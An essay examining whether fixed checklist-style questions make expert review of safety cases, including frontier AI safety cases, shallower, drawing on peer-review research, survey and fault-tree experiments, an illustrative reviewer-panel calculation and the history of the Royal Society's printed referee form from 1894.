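# Checklist-style questions and the depth of expert review of safety cases

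## What a safety case is, who reviews it, and what depth means

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system argue, step by step and from evidence, that using it in a stated way and setting is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal beginnings to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice has since spread to railways, petrochemical plants, aircraft, military equipment and self-driving cars. Companies in many of these industries used to show safety by following set design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to work out how their own systems could fail. Since 2024, researchers, governments and developers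 have applied the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some AI companies also publish risk reports, which serve the same purpose as safety cases in a looser form by arguing how large the risks from their models are.

Someone other than the author normally reviews a safety case, and whoever commissions the review has to decide how far to steer it. They can give every reviewer the same list of questions, or let the experts criticise whatever they think matters. A list helps reviewers remember every topic and makes their answers easier to compare. The worry is that experts will answer the listed questions briefly and stop, making the review shorter or shallower than it would otherwise have been. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of list and on what counts as shallow.

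### A small example

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case, such as one for releasing a language model to the public, into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their illustrative sketch, the objective is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. Narrower claims would support an objective like that. One sample claim from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, is that the model cannot meaningfully help anyone develop a biological weapon.

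That can serve as the top claim of a miniature safety case. The argument for it might have two parts: experts have listed the difficult laboratory steps that any would-be weapon maker must get through, and the model cannot help a novice through any of them. The evidence is the record of the expert consultation and the model's low scores on written questions about laboratory protocols. The scope is one year of release through an online interface. A reviewer has to check whether the evidence supports each part and whether the two parts, if true, establish the top claim.

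A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step of the argument, which the authors must answer or accept as remaining risk. For example, the testers put each question to the model once, but a real user could ask follow-up questions for weeks. This weakens the inference from the scores to the claim that the model cannot help, without casting doubt on the scores themselves.

Under *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building and checking such arguments introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name, the team documents its search for defeaters. It either refutes each defeater with further evidence or accepts it as a residual doubt, and according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until this has been done for every defeater. In the example, the developer could rerun the tests with long conversations, or could judge the remaining risk small and explain why.

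An open defeater does not necessarily invalidate a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a table of defeaters to its own safety case, some of them still open. Many would be fatal to an argument based only on what the model is unable to do, but they matter less there because the case relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards. The importance of a defeater therefore depends on what else supports the argument, and a reviewer who lists ten without saying which would change the conclusion has left much of the review undone.

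### Who reviews, and for what decision

The organisation that developed a system and an outside body usually both review its safety case before anyone approves the system for use. Outsiders are involved partly because of confirmation bias, since people building a case for a system tend to read ambiguous results as support for it. Developers also have an interest in the answer, because a negative one may mean months of delay. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives both problems as grounds for external review. Buhl and colleagues draw the same lesson from older industries, where safety cases without a capable reviewer have suffered badly from error and confirmation bias. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues explain as a bureaucratic exercise that merely rubber-stamps the argument.

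Outside reviewers are independent, but they know the system less well than the safety case's authors do. Authors often write as if the reader knew it equally well, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists the resulting confusion among the standard difficulties of manual review. Talking with the authors helps. All 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) had used independent or peer review of assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. One thought that "a big open discussion between several reviewers and the authors" was the best way to gain confidence, and another described reviewers working against checklists. Both open discussion and checklist review are therefore already in ordinary use.

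The review informs a decision about whether to build, buy or license a system or put it into service. In nuclear power and on the railways, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting the licence. For AI models, the developer's own management still mostly makes the decision, and the external review is advice. Either way, the decision-maker most needs reviewers to point out any flaw that should change the decision.

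### Closed questions, prose questions and open-ended review

Review formats differ in how much they constrain the reviewer, as the biological weapons example can show. The reviewer answers a closed question with a yes or no, a tick or a rating: "Do the protocol questions cover every laboratory step on the experts' list? Yes / No / Cannot tell." A prose question sets the topic, but the reviewer answers in their own words: "How well do the protocol questions measure the help that a real user could get from the model? Give your reasons." In open-ended review, the expert decides what to examine and what to write, so the only question is something like "What, if anything, is wrong with the argument that this model cannot help make a biological weapon?"

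An expert who has thought of the defeater about follow-up questions can truthfully answer yes to the closed question without mentioning it. The prose question gives the expert an obvious place to raise it. In open-ended review, its appearance depends on whether the expert spends any time on the test design.

Real forms often mix question types, and they change. Many conference forms combine numerical ratings with headed text boxes. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR, a machine learning conference, gave reviewers a single text box from 2018 to 2021 and has used a structured form since 2023. The topics that the AI company Anthropic sets for outside reviewers of its risk reports belong with the prose questions.

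People call nearly all of this a "checklist", which causes confusion. Superchi, González and colleagues (2019), in *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports*, use the word for any rating tool that gives no overall score. When Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case is not a checklist of best practices, they mean the contents of the case, not the reviewer's questions. These differences matter because evidence about closed questions may not apply to prose questions, or vice versa. A tick takes a second and leaves no reasoning for anyone to check, while a prose answer can run to several pages. If a study finds that "checklists" make reviewers careless, we first need to know whether the reviewers were ticking boxes or writing answers.

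"Open-ended" has a second meaning. The Frontier Model Forum uses it for outside assessors who test a model with methods of their own choosing. It puts the review of safety cases under a separate heading, "holistic review", which examines the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. An expert can criticise a document freely without using the model. The Forum acknowledges that such a review is limited, because a document describes the intended design, which may differ from what the developer is running.

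### Measuring depth

The depth of a review is the extent to which the reviewer finds and explains the flaws that matter to the decision. Nobody can measure this directly for a real safety case, because nobody has a full list of its flaws. Researchers use proxies instead, most of them developed for peer review of scientific papers, and some have a hidden bias toward one review format.

Word count is the easiest measure of depth to collect. Maddi and Miotti (2024), in *On The Peer Review Reports*, found that referee reports of 947 words or more are associated with higher citation counts for the article, and they take this to mean that longer reports ask for more improvements. But length also varies with things that have little to do with care. According to *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review* (2025), reviews of Swiss grant proposals averaged 928 words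 in the social sciences and humanities and 573 in mathematics. Reviewers wrote most about middling proposals and less about the worst ones, presumably because a hopeless proposal needs little explanation.

Length can also bias readers' judgments of a review. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, and padded them with repeated headings, repeated summaries and the paper's own abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding anything of substance. Each of 458 evaluators then saw either an original or a padded version, chosen at random. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale of overall quality. The largest gain on any single criterion, 0.83 points on a five-point scale, was for covering all the required aspects. If a question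 list led to shorter reports, human graders might mark them down for length alone, making the list look worse than it is.

A count of the aspects or points a review covers is harder to inflate with filler. Kuznetsov and colleagues used a language model to split conference reviews into separate points and found an average of about 11 per review. They also measured how far authors could act on each comment and whether it referred to a specific part of the paper. Their combined score looks sensible at the extremes. The top-scoring review ran to ten pages, and the paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship. The lowest-scoring review consisted entirely of "I will add it tomorrow". But coverage of aspects is close to useless for comparing fixed questions with open-ended review, because fixed questions produce it automatically, even when the reviewer writes only one dull sentence under each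 heading.

Coverage can also mean the share of all existing flaws that a reviewer finds, which is much closer to depth. Calculating that share requires knowing how many flaws there are, so researchers usually plant them. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, three papers with nine major errors planted in each. On average they found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

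Counting the planted flaws that reviewers find treats an expert who stops early as one who failed. In another BMJ test, according to the journal's former editor Richard Smith, some 300 reviewers received a paper with eight planted errors, and none found more than five. One of them was Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford. She later explained in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had told the journal the paper was probably beyond saving, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list on request. Nobody asked for it. Her paragraph gave an editor enough to decide whether to publish, but it counted for at most three of the eight errors in the experiment.

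Early stopping is unlikely to be the full explanation, however. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did, and they can hardly have stopped because they had already found grounds for rejection. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, compared with more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection. Planted flaws remain the best measure of what reviewers miss, but a simple count weights trivial and fatal flaws equally and leaves out real problems that the experimenters had not thought of.

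Journals more often rely on editors' judgement, and the best-known tool is the Review Quality Instrument. An editor rates from 1 to 5 whether the reviewer discussed the importance of the research question, the paper's originality and the authors' interpretation, identified the method's strengths and weaknesses, made useful comments on the presentation, was constructive, and backed up the comments with examples. The average leaves out an eighth item, on tone. Two editors rating the same reviews agreed only moderately, with weighted kappas (0 means chance agreement, 1 perfect agreement) of 0.38 to 0.67 depending on the item. Superchi and colleagues collected 24 such tools and found that none came with a definition of quality.

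These scores carry some information. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which editors' ratings of reviews rose somewhat with the number of known flaws the reviewers had reported. But an editor can give high marks to a thorough, courteous review that reaches the wrong verdict. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) examined 200 papers at two journals, each with one reviewer whom the authors had suggested and one from elsewhere. The two groups scored about the same on the instrument, but the author-suggested reviewers were far more likely to recommend acceptance, and the other reviewers' recommendations better predicted the editors' final decisions. A developer who picks its own reviewers could presumably get the same pattern. The instrument is also a fixed list,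 so a review form with matching headings could raise the score without the reviewers having thought any harder.

Agreement between reviewers is another possible measure of depth. In 2021, NeurIPS sent a set of submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about acceptance on 23.0% of them, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The figure in a similar experiment in 2014 was 25.9%. High agreement is reassuring if one wants consistent decisions, but it is weak evidence of depth, since two experts may agree because both overlooked the same thing. If they disagree because each has found a different real flaw, the person deciding on a safety case is better off than if they had agreed.

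That leaves the review's effect on the final document or decision, which is in principle what everyone cares about. Studies of journals treat this as a separate outcome from the quality of the reviewer's report. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* describes a scale with 34 items, but even that measures how fully authors described their research, not how good the research was. The effect is harder to measure for safety cases, because a developer can answer a deep criticism by softening a sentence, and a sound case may survive a searching review unchanged. It is also sometimes unclear whether the document and the decision are connected. The outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model.

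## How a fixed list of questions can change what an expert finds and writes

While an expert reads a safety case, a fixed list of questions can draw their attention to some steps and away from others. When they write the review, the list determines what they have to answer and can make them think they are done once they have answered it. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied both effects, but mostly in people doing much simpler tasks than reviewing a long technical argument, so applying their results to safety cases takes some guesswork.

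### Reminding experts and making them answer

One argument for lists is that competent people overlook a lot. In the planted-error trial, many of the BMJ's reviewers missed the biased randomisation. Presumably they knew what biased randomisation was, and a question about it would have prompted them to check. In the biological weapons example, the question "How long could the testers talk to the model?" might be enough to bring the defeater about follow-up questions to mind.

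A list also requires the reviewer to answer each question. If an open-ended review doesn't mention test design, the decision-maker cannot tell whether the expert checked it and was satisfied or never looked. A question that asks for a prose answer removes some of that doubt. Even "I don't know enough about laboratory work to judge this" is useful, because the decision-maker then knows to ask somebody else.

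Two experiments that the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published in 1987 show both the benefit and the drawback of reminding people of possible answers. They asked some Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. Others heard a list of four problems that people rarely mention unprompted (the quality of public schools, pollution, legalised abortion and the energy shortage) and could name a different one if they preferred. About 2% of the people who answered the open question named one of the four, compared with 60% of those who heard the list. Letting people name a different problem did little to stop the list from dominating the answers.

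Schuman and Scott's other experiment asked about the most important events or changes of the previous 50 years. Only about 1% of people volunteered the invention of the computer, but around 30% chose it when it was on a list. The open question had probably made people think of wars and assassinations, and the list reminded them of something they considered important. So a list can pull answers towards minor matters or bring up a major one that people would otherwise have left out, and it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which has happened. The 60% figure probably overstates the danger for expert review, though, because Schuman and Scott's respondents had to pick the most important problem, whereas a reviewer can report as many flaws as they like.

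*Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer 1991) tested experimentally whether people answering open-ended questions mention what matters to them or only what is easiest to put into words. It found that their comments do, on balance, reflect their important concerns. This supports open-ended questions less strongly for experts than for voters, who are the authority on what concerns them, because an expert's main concern may be an interesting technical point with no bearing on whether the model is safe to release.

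### What people miss when a list leaves it out

Engineers draw a fault tree to show how a system can fail. The failure goes at the top, the main causes branch off below it, and more specific causes branch off from those. A list of review questions resembles the top row of branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied what people do when some branches are missing.

Researchers showed 93 students a tree of the ways a car can fail to start. It had six main causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a branch called "All Other Problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. Everyone estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces the instructions, which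 included a warning that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Anyone who noticed the missing causes should have moved those causes' share of failures to "All Other Problems". The table shows how many failures out of 100 people assigned to that branch. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and compared them with 13 other mechanics who had seen the full tree.

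| Who saw the pruned tree | Causes removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" should have become | "Other" became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

Students attributed most of the failures from the omitted causes to the causes still listed. The battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent among those who saw the first pruned tree. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged that cars fail to start less often overall. This result is more worrying for safety cases, since it suggests that a reviewer with a short list of possible problems might judge the whole system to be safer.

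Expertise seems to give partial protection against the effect of omissions. The mechanics moved the "other" share about 40% of the way to where it should have been, while the students with the same pruned tree moved it only 16% of the way. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. The groups of mechanics were small, but in the experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased by pruned trees, though they still failed to adjust completely. Outside reviewers of a safety case have this kind of general expertise, but they know the particular system less well than its developers do.

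Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. If a review form has seven questions about dangerous-capability tests and one about the security of the model's weights, reviewers may treat the tests as the bigger issue simply because they take up more of the page.

Why do people fail to adjust? Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations:

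- *Availability:* people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring very few to mind.
- *Ambiguity:* it is unclear where some causes belong, so people count them under a branch that they can see.
- *Credibility:* people assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

Availability was a broad source of the bias, and ambiguity added to it wherever the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of it.

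Telling reviewers that a list is incomplete may not make them consider the topics it omits. Such a note might be enough if reviewers ignored those topics because they trusted the list's author, but the fault-tree instructions contained one and people still neglected what was missing. "Any other comments?" at the end of a review form is much like the fault tree's "All Other Problems", and I expect it to be about as weak a reminder.

 

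The credibility result may not fully carry over to real reviews because experts, unlike students in a laboratory, work under contract. An expert whom a company pays to answer eight questions may reasonably decide that a ninth topic is out of scope or that someone else is dealing with it.

Even a list with no gaps can miss flaws that lie between its items. Among the ways in which experts overlook paths to disaster, Slovic and colleagues include the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The plant had five emergency core cooling systems, and the designers intended its safety systems to be independent. But the control cables ran close together, so a single fire damaged all five. A reviewer with one question per cooling system could have answered every question correctly and still missed the problem. (A good list would include a question about single events that could disable several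 safeguards, but its author has to think of that first.)

The fault-tree experiments are limited because people estimated proportions and never had to inspect a car. A reviewer can consult the safety case, and its text also provides reminders. Experiments in which software inspectors and auditors search for known flaws are closer to the real task.

### When reminders get in the way

Memory research suggests that a checklist could make it harder to think of things that are not on it. In the standard experiment, people study a list of words and then try to recall them. Some receive part of the list, often half, as a hint, and they usually recall fewer of the remaining words than people who receive no hint. Psychologists call this part-list cueing impairment, and Norman Slamecka first reported it in 1968.

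*Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of more than 50 years of these experiments. The average effect was −0.55 standard deviations in 47 samples that compared separate groups of people, which means that the average person without hints did better than roughly 70% of those with them. The average effect was −0.45 in 49 samples that tested the same people with and without hints. About 85% of the samples in each set showed some impairment.

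There are two main explanations for why people who are given some words from a list as hints recall fewer of the others. The hints may disrupt the order in which a person was going to retrieve the words, or reading them may suppress the memory of the rest. Disruption could plausibly affect reviewers too, because an expert who would naturally work down from the top claim, asking at each step what could go wrong, has to follow the order of the form instead. In some experiments people recalled the missing words once the researchers removed the hints, which fits the disruption explanation, but in others they did not.

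Much of this may not apply to experts. The participants were mostly undergraduates recalling words they had learned a few minutes earlier, whereas experts rely on knowledge they acquired years ago. The impairment shrank as the delay between learning and recall grew, and in some studies with delays of half an hour or more the hints helped. The results for general knowledge are mixed. Two teams tested recall of the US states, and only one found that hints hurt it. A third tested categories including planets and Pixar films, and found that hints hurt recall for some and helped for others. The published effects may also be too large, since the 13 unpublished samples averaged only −0.18.

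In experiments on word lists, hints from one category do not seem to interfere with recall from another, and a single hint per category often helps. If reviewing works in a similar way, a few broad prose questions should do little harm, while 30 narrow questions about capability tests might make it harder to think of other problems with the tests. But these experiments are weak evidence about expert review, and the fault-tree results are a better reason to worry about omissions.

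### Answers that are good enough

Experts may also settle for less than they could find. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied the term *satisficing* to people who give a satisfactory answer when the best answer would take a lot of effort. Some search their memory carelessly or stop early, so they pick the first reasonable option or agree with whatever the question asserts. Others skip the search and, for example, give every item the same rating. In his account, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as people's ability or motivation falls.

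Safety cases are very hard to review, so even able reviewers who care about the result may be tempted to answer a checklist superficially. Answering "Does the evidence support the claim that the model cannot help a novice?" properly could take days, while ticking "yes" takes a second. The wording can make the tick even more tempting. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) covers acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. A question that repeats the developer's own claim and asks whether the reviewer agrees invites acquiescence. "Which laboratory step do the tests cover least well?" is harder to answer with little effort, since the reviewer has to look at the steps to name one.

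Open-ended review also lets an unmotivated expert avoid the work. The expert can write two friendly paragraphs, and there are no blank boxes to show what is missing. A list probably improves the worst reviews by requiring at least something on every topic. But it may also make the best reviews worse, because an expert who has filled in the last box can justify stopping.

An expert who divides ten hours evenly among 40 questions has 15 minutes for each and none left for problems the questions do not mention. Printed forms, such as the one the Royal Society sent its referees from 1894, also limit how much people can easily write under each heading. An expert who has found one fatal flaw may need most of the ten hours to establish it, and a form that gives equal room to every topic makes that harder.

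### One reviewer or four

Whether a list helps on balance also depends on how many people review the safety case. In an example with invented numbers, a safety case has 20 flaws, and a fixed question list covers 12 of them. Without the list, each expert has a 40% chance of finding any given flaw. With the list, each expert has a 70% chance of finding a listed flaw and a 10% chance of finding an unlisted one. The reviewers work independently.

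If each of n reviewers finds a flaw with probability p, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the panel finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For four reviewers without the list, each with p = 0.4, that is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87, or an average of 17.4 of the 20 flaws. For reviewers with the list, one calculates the average number found separately for the 12 listed and 8 unlisted flaws, then adds the two.

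| Reviewers | Found freely | Found with the list | Listed flaws found with the list | Unlisted flaws found with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 14.7 | 11.9 | 2.8 |

A single reviewer does better with the list, two do slightly worse, and four do clearly worse, because reviewers with the list duplicate each other's findings. The second reviewer with the list finds 8.4 listed flaws on average, but the first has already reported 70% of them. Counting unlisted flaws, the second reviewer adds only 3.2, whereas a second reviewer without the list adds 4.8. Four reviewers with the list find almost all the listed flaws but still miss about five of the eight unlisted ones.

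The total may matter less than whether reviewers find a flaw that would change the decision. Suppose that exactly one of the 20 flaws would do so. If it is on the list, four reviewers with the list have a 99% chance of finding it, compared with 87% for four reviewers without it. If it is not on the list, the chances are 34% with the list and 87% without. So the value of the list depends heavily on whether its author anticipated the kind of flaw that proves fatal, which is easier for a mature technology than for a new one.

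However, reviewers don't all need the same instructions. With the same invented numbers, one reviewer with the list and three without find 17.7 flaws, slightly more than four without it. In a panel of two, one of each finds 13.5, more than two reviewers with the list or two without.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions, especially the drop from 40% to 10% in the rate of finding unlisted flaws. With four reviewers, the panel with the list finds fewer flaws than the panel without it only if the list lowers that rate below about 25%. If the rate fell only to 30%, the panel with the list would find 18.0 flaws, and it would outperform the other panel at every size in the table. None of the experiments above gives a figure for this drop.

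Independence matters just as much. Suppose that free reviewers tend to notice the same things, perhaps because they trained in the same field. Ten of the flaws are easy, and each free reviewer finds them 70% of the time, while the other ten are hard, and each finds them 10% of the time. The average is still 40%, so one reviewer finds 8.0 flaws. But two now find 11.0 and four find 13.4, fewer than the 12.4 and 14.7 they find with the list. In the extreme case, where all reviewers find exactly the same flaws, a panel of any size does no better than one person and finds 8.0 flaws without the list and 9.2 with it. The list hurt the panel in the original example because it made independent reviewers more alike, so it does less harm when they are already alike.

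### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms make different predictions about what should happen when reviewers switch from open-ended review to a fixed list.

| Mechanism | Length | Coverage of listed topics | Agreement between reviewers | Unlisted flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding | Longer | Higher, with more real flaws found | Higher | No change |
| Duty to answer | Longer, mainly for reviewers who would have written little | Nearly complete | Higher on which topics come up | No change |
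| Omission from the list | About the same | Higher | Higher | Fewer |
| Interference with memory | Slightly shorter | Little change | Little change | Fewer, mainly close to listed topics |
| Satisficing | Shorter | Complete on paper, with thin answers | Higher, especially on ticks and ratings | Fewer, because reviewers stop at the last question |
| Limited time and space | Capped | Even but thin | Little change | Fewer |

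Both helpful and harmful mechanisms raise agreement among reviewers, so a rise in agreement is little evidence about the depth of review. Length is somewhat more informative, since a sharp fall would suggest that reviewers are satisficing or that the form gives them too little space. But reviews could also get longer while reviewers stop reporting flaws that the list does not mention. The last column separates the helpful mechanisms from the harmful ones. To fill it in, researchers need documents with known flaws that are not on the list.

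The harmful mechanisms also need different remedies. If experts forget issues that aren't on the list, they can write down their own criticisms before they see it. That doesn't help an expert who is short of time, and it may make satisficing worse, because answering the list becomes extra work after the more interesting part of the review.

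## The Royal Society's printed referee form, 1894 to the 1950s

The Royal Society of London, Britain's national academy of science, moved from open-ended review to fixed questions in the 1890s and kept its referees' reports from before and after. Its archive therefore shows what happened when experts who were used to writing freely got a form to fill in. But the Society didn't plan the change as an experiment, and its journals and its referees' workload also changed a lot over the same decades.

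### Referees who wrote letters

The Society published two journals, the *Philosophical Transactions* for long papers and the *Proceedings* for shorter ones. Only its elected members, called fellows, could submit papers, but they could submit outsiders' work as well as their own. From December 1831 the committee that chose papers could ask other fellows for a report. This review was almost entirely open-ended. The historian Aileen Fyfe notes that the usual invitation in the mid-nineteenth century set out no criteria, because the Society assumed that a fellow would know a publishable paper when he saw one. *Managing the Growth of Peer Review at the Royal Society Journals, 1865-1965* (Fyfe, Squazzoni and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the 1880s the Society still asked only for an opinion on a paper's "eligibility".

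Referees replied by letter. *Referee Reports*, Louisiane Ferlier's introduction to the archive, mentions digressions and personal correspondence. In August 1877 the physicist Robert Clifton wrote 24 pages about two short papers on crystals and light (listed in the Society's catalogue as *Referee's report by Robert Bellamy Clifton*). He apologised for "this tremendously long letter" and explained that it might be unintelligible because he had written it at different times, with many interruptions. The letter was presumably so long partly because he had not had time to cut it.

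Other letters were brief. In 1879 George Gabriel Stokes, the Society's longtime secretary, wrote two pages recommending a lecture by William Crookes and asking for colour illustrations.

Referees who wrote free-form letters weren't always careful, either. In early 1894 the physicist G. F. Fitzgerald was refereeing a long paper on the ether by Joseph Larmor. He admitted that he was reading it in instalments, which didn't do it justice, and he took until mid-April to report. He was, however, allowed to question Larmor directly, which few referees can do today. In the best-known failure of the letter system, referees in 1845 turned down a paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory of gases. It stayed in the archive until Lord Rayleigh found it and had it published in 1892.

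### Evans's questions

The fixed questions began as a way to save money on printing. *A History of Scientific Journals*, by Fyfe and several co-authors, describes how the Society's treasurer, John Evans, discovered in April 1894 that the papers already accepted for that year would cost about £2,600 to publish. He thought the Society could afford about £1,800. He sold £1,000 of its investments to cover the gap and drafted questions for referees, such as whether any section was unnecessary and whether the author could reduce the illustrations "with a view to economy".

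The astronomer George Darwin, one of the first referees to answer, conceded in December 1894 that some figures in a paper by Karl Pearson could shrink without much loss, but he called them very interesting and wanted them cut only if the Society could not afford them. Other referees were no keener to save the Society money, and by June 1901 the next treasurer was warning that half a year's papers had used up nearly the whole annual budget for the *Transactions*. So Evans's list got referees to address a topic they would probably have ignored, but it hardly changed what they recommended.

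Sources give different dates for the form, but the dates are consistent because the questions came before the printed sheet. Evans wrote the questions in 1894. According to *1925*, a short web history of the forms from the University of St Andrews, the Society first wrote the seven questions by hand into its covering letter. Ferlier and AIM25's archive description, *Referees Reports*, both date the printed sheet to 1898. The copies reproduced in *A History of Scientific Journals* are from 1899 and consist of a sheet of instructions and a separate report form with spaces for the answers.

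The catalogue lists the questions on the later forms in its entries for whole volumes of reports. The earliest entry used here is *Referees' reports* for 1903–06, and those for 1912, 1915, 1940 and 1953 show how the form developed. The questions are shortened here.

| Form | Volumes | What the referee had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, for the *Transactions* | 1903–06, 1912 | Publish it there? In full or in part, and which part? Any modifications, and of what nature? Which illustrations? General remarks |
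| C, for the *Proceedings* | 1903–06, 1912 | Publish it there? As it stands or modified? All the illustrations? If unpublished, read it at a meeting? General remarks |
| D, for both | From 1915 | Read it at a meeting? Publish it? In which journal? In full, in part, or with material modifications? Which illustrations? General remarks |
| E, for both | 1940, 1953 | Read it at a meeting? Enough scientific interest for the space? Anything redundant? Publish it? In which journal? Could another body publish it? General remarks |

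None of these questions is about whether the paper is correct. A referee who found a mistake in the mathematics had to put it under modifications or general remarks. If the questions on a safety case form were whether to approve the system, for which uses and on what conditions, with one box at the bottom for everything else, reviewers could fill it in completely without assessing the argument.

The questions also became more closed. On form A the referee had to say what kind of modifications the paper needed, which calls for an answer in prose. On form D, which followed the Society's new rules of 1914, the referee only had to say whether any were necessary.

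The mathematician Louis Filon pushed for a larger revision in the 1930s, when submissions were overwhelming the editorial office. He wanted referees to have clearer criteria and more freedom to recommend rejection. By 1940 the form included his test of whether a paper had enough scientific interest for the space it took. Before 1937, the advice on rejection had mentioned only papers that belonged in another journal. New guidance that year told referees to recommend rejection for an unmistakable logical fallacy or evident experimental error, but not merely because they disagreed with the author's conclusions.

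Fyfe adds that the revised form asked for suggestions that would help the author improve or correct the paper, instead of general remarks. The change matters because a request for corrections directs the referee to look for faults. Its date is uncertain. Fyfe illustrates it with a form from 1957, but the catalogue still lists "General remarks" on the forms of 1940 and 1953. Either that box changed later than the rest of the form, or the cataloguers used a short label for the new wording.

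### What happened to the reports

According to *A History of Scientific Journals*, the printed form encouraged brevity. Referees could answer most of the questions in a couple of words, and the most open-ended one came at the foot of the page, where there was room for perhaps a paragraph. At first referees filled in the form in various ways, but by the 1920s most of them used it as intended, and favourable reports commonly said only that the Society should publish the paper in full. Unfavourable reports also got shorter. One referee wrote that a paper "offers nothing to a well worn subject".

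The University of St Andrews gives the example of a very short report by the mathematician Horace Lamb on a 1925 paper by Hertha Ayrton, an electrical engineer. The Society had refused to consider her for a fellowship in 1902 because she was a married woman. The 1925 date is puzzling, since Ayrton died in 1923. The catalogue has at least three reports by Lamb on her work, all from after the form was introduced, and they differ a great deal.

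In June 1904 Lamb wrote a four-page report, on form A, on Ayrton's paper about how ripple marks form in sand. He thought the experiments interesting and important but advised against publishing the paper in the *Transactions* and suggested a compressed version for the *Proceedings*. He wrote that Ayrton had reasoned in terms of velocity and neglected viscosity, and that she should cite Osborne Reynolds's experiments. He also thought she had not clearly recognised one effect of gravity, and he found the lines with arrowheads in her eighth figure "mysterious". This is a deep review by most standards, since it has a verdict, a central objection and several specific corrections.

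Lamb's report of March 1915 is on form D, and the catalogue's one-line summary is that he recommended publishing the paper in full in the *Proceedings*. This may be the succinct report that St Andrews refers to. But the catalogue also has a report by Lamb from April 1926, on a paper by Ayrton that the Society published after her death. He said he would have returned the paper for changes if she had been alive, but he recommended publishing it as it stood.

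So Lamb, reviewing the same author on a printed form, wrote a detailed critique once and a single line another time. The catalogue doesn't show whether he thought less hard in 1915 or simply had no objections, and someone reading only his report couldn't have told either.

### Busier referees and easier papers

Heavier workloads may also have made reports shorter, whatever form referees had. The Society needed about 100 reports in 1910 and about 400 in 1930. Fyfe, Squazzoni and colleagues found that the average referee went from writing about 1.5 reports a year to about 2.5, and that the share written by the most active fifth rose from about 37% to about half. By the middle of the century, a handful of fellows were writing more than sixteen a year.

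Workload can't fully explain the short reports. The three curt rejections that *A History of Scientific Journals* quotes date from 1910, 1911 and 1913. In 1910 the Society was asking for about as many reports as it had in the late nineteenth century, so those referees had the form but not yet the large increase in papers. That is modest evidence that the form itself made reports shorter, since the historians presumably chose those three reports for being short.

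A bigger problem for the inference is that the Society began to referee different papers. Before the First World War, the chair of the relevant committee and one of the secretaries approved 60–70% of published papers without asking a referee. By 1930 only about 20% were published without one. If the mix of submissions stayed the same, at least half of the papers that went to a referee in 1930 would not have done so twenty years earlier. These additional papers were mostly short ones for the *Proceedings*, which the officers had previously thought safe to approve themselves. The median *Proceedings* paper in the 1920s was about 15 pages long, compared with 30 to 40 for the *Transactions*.

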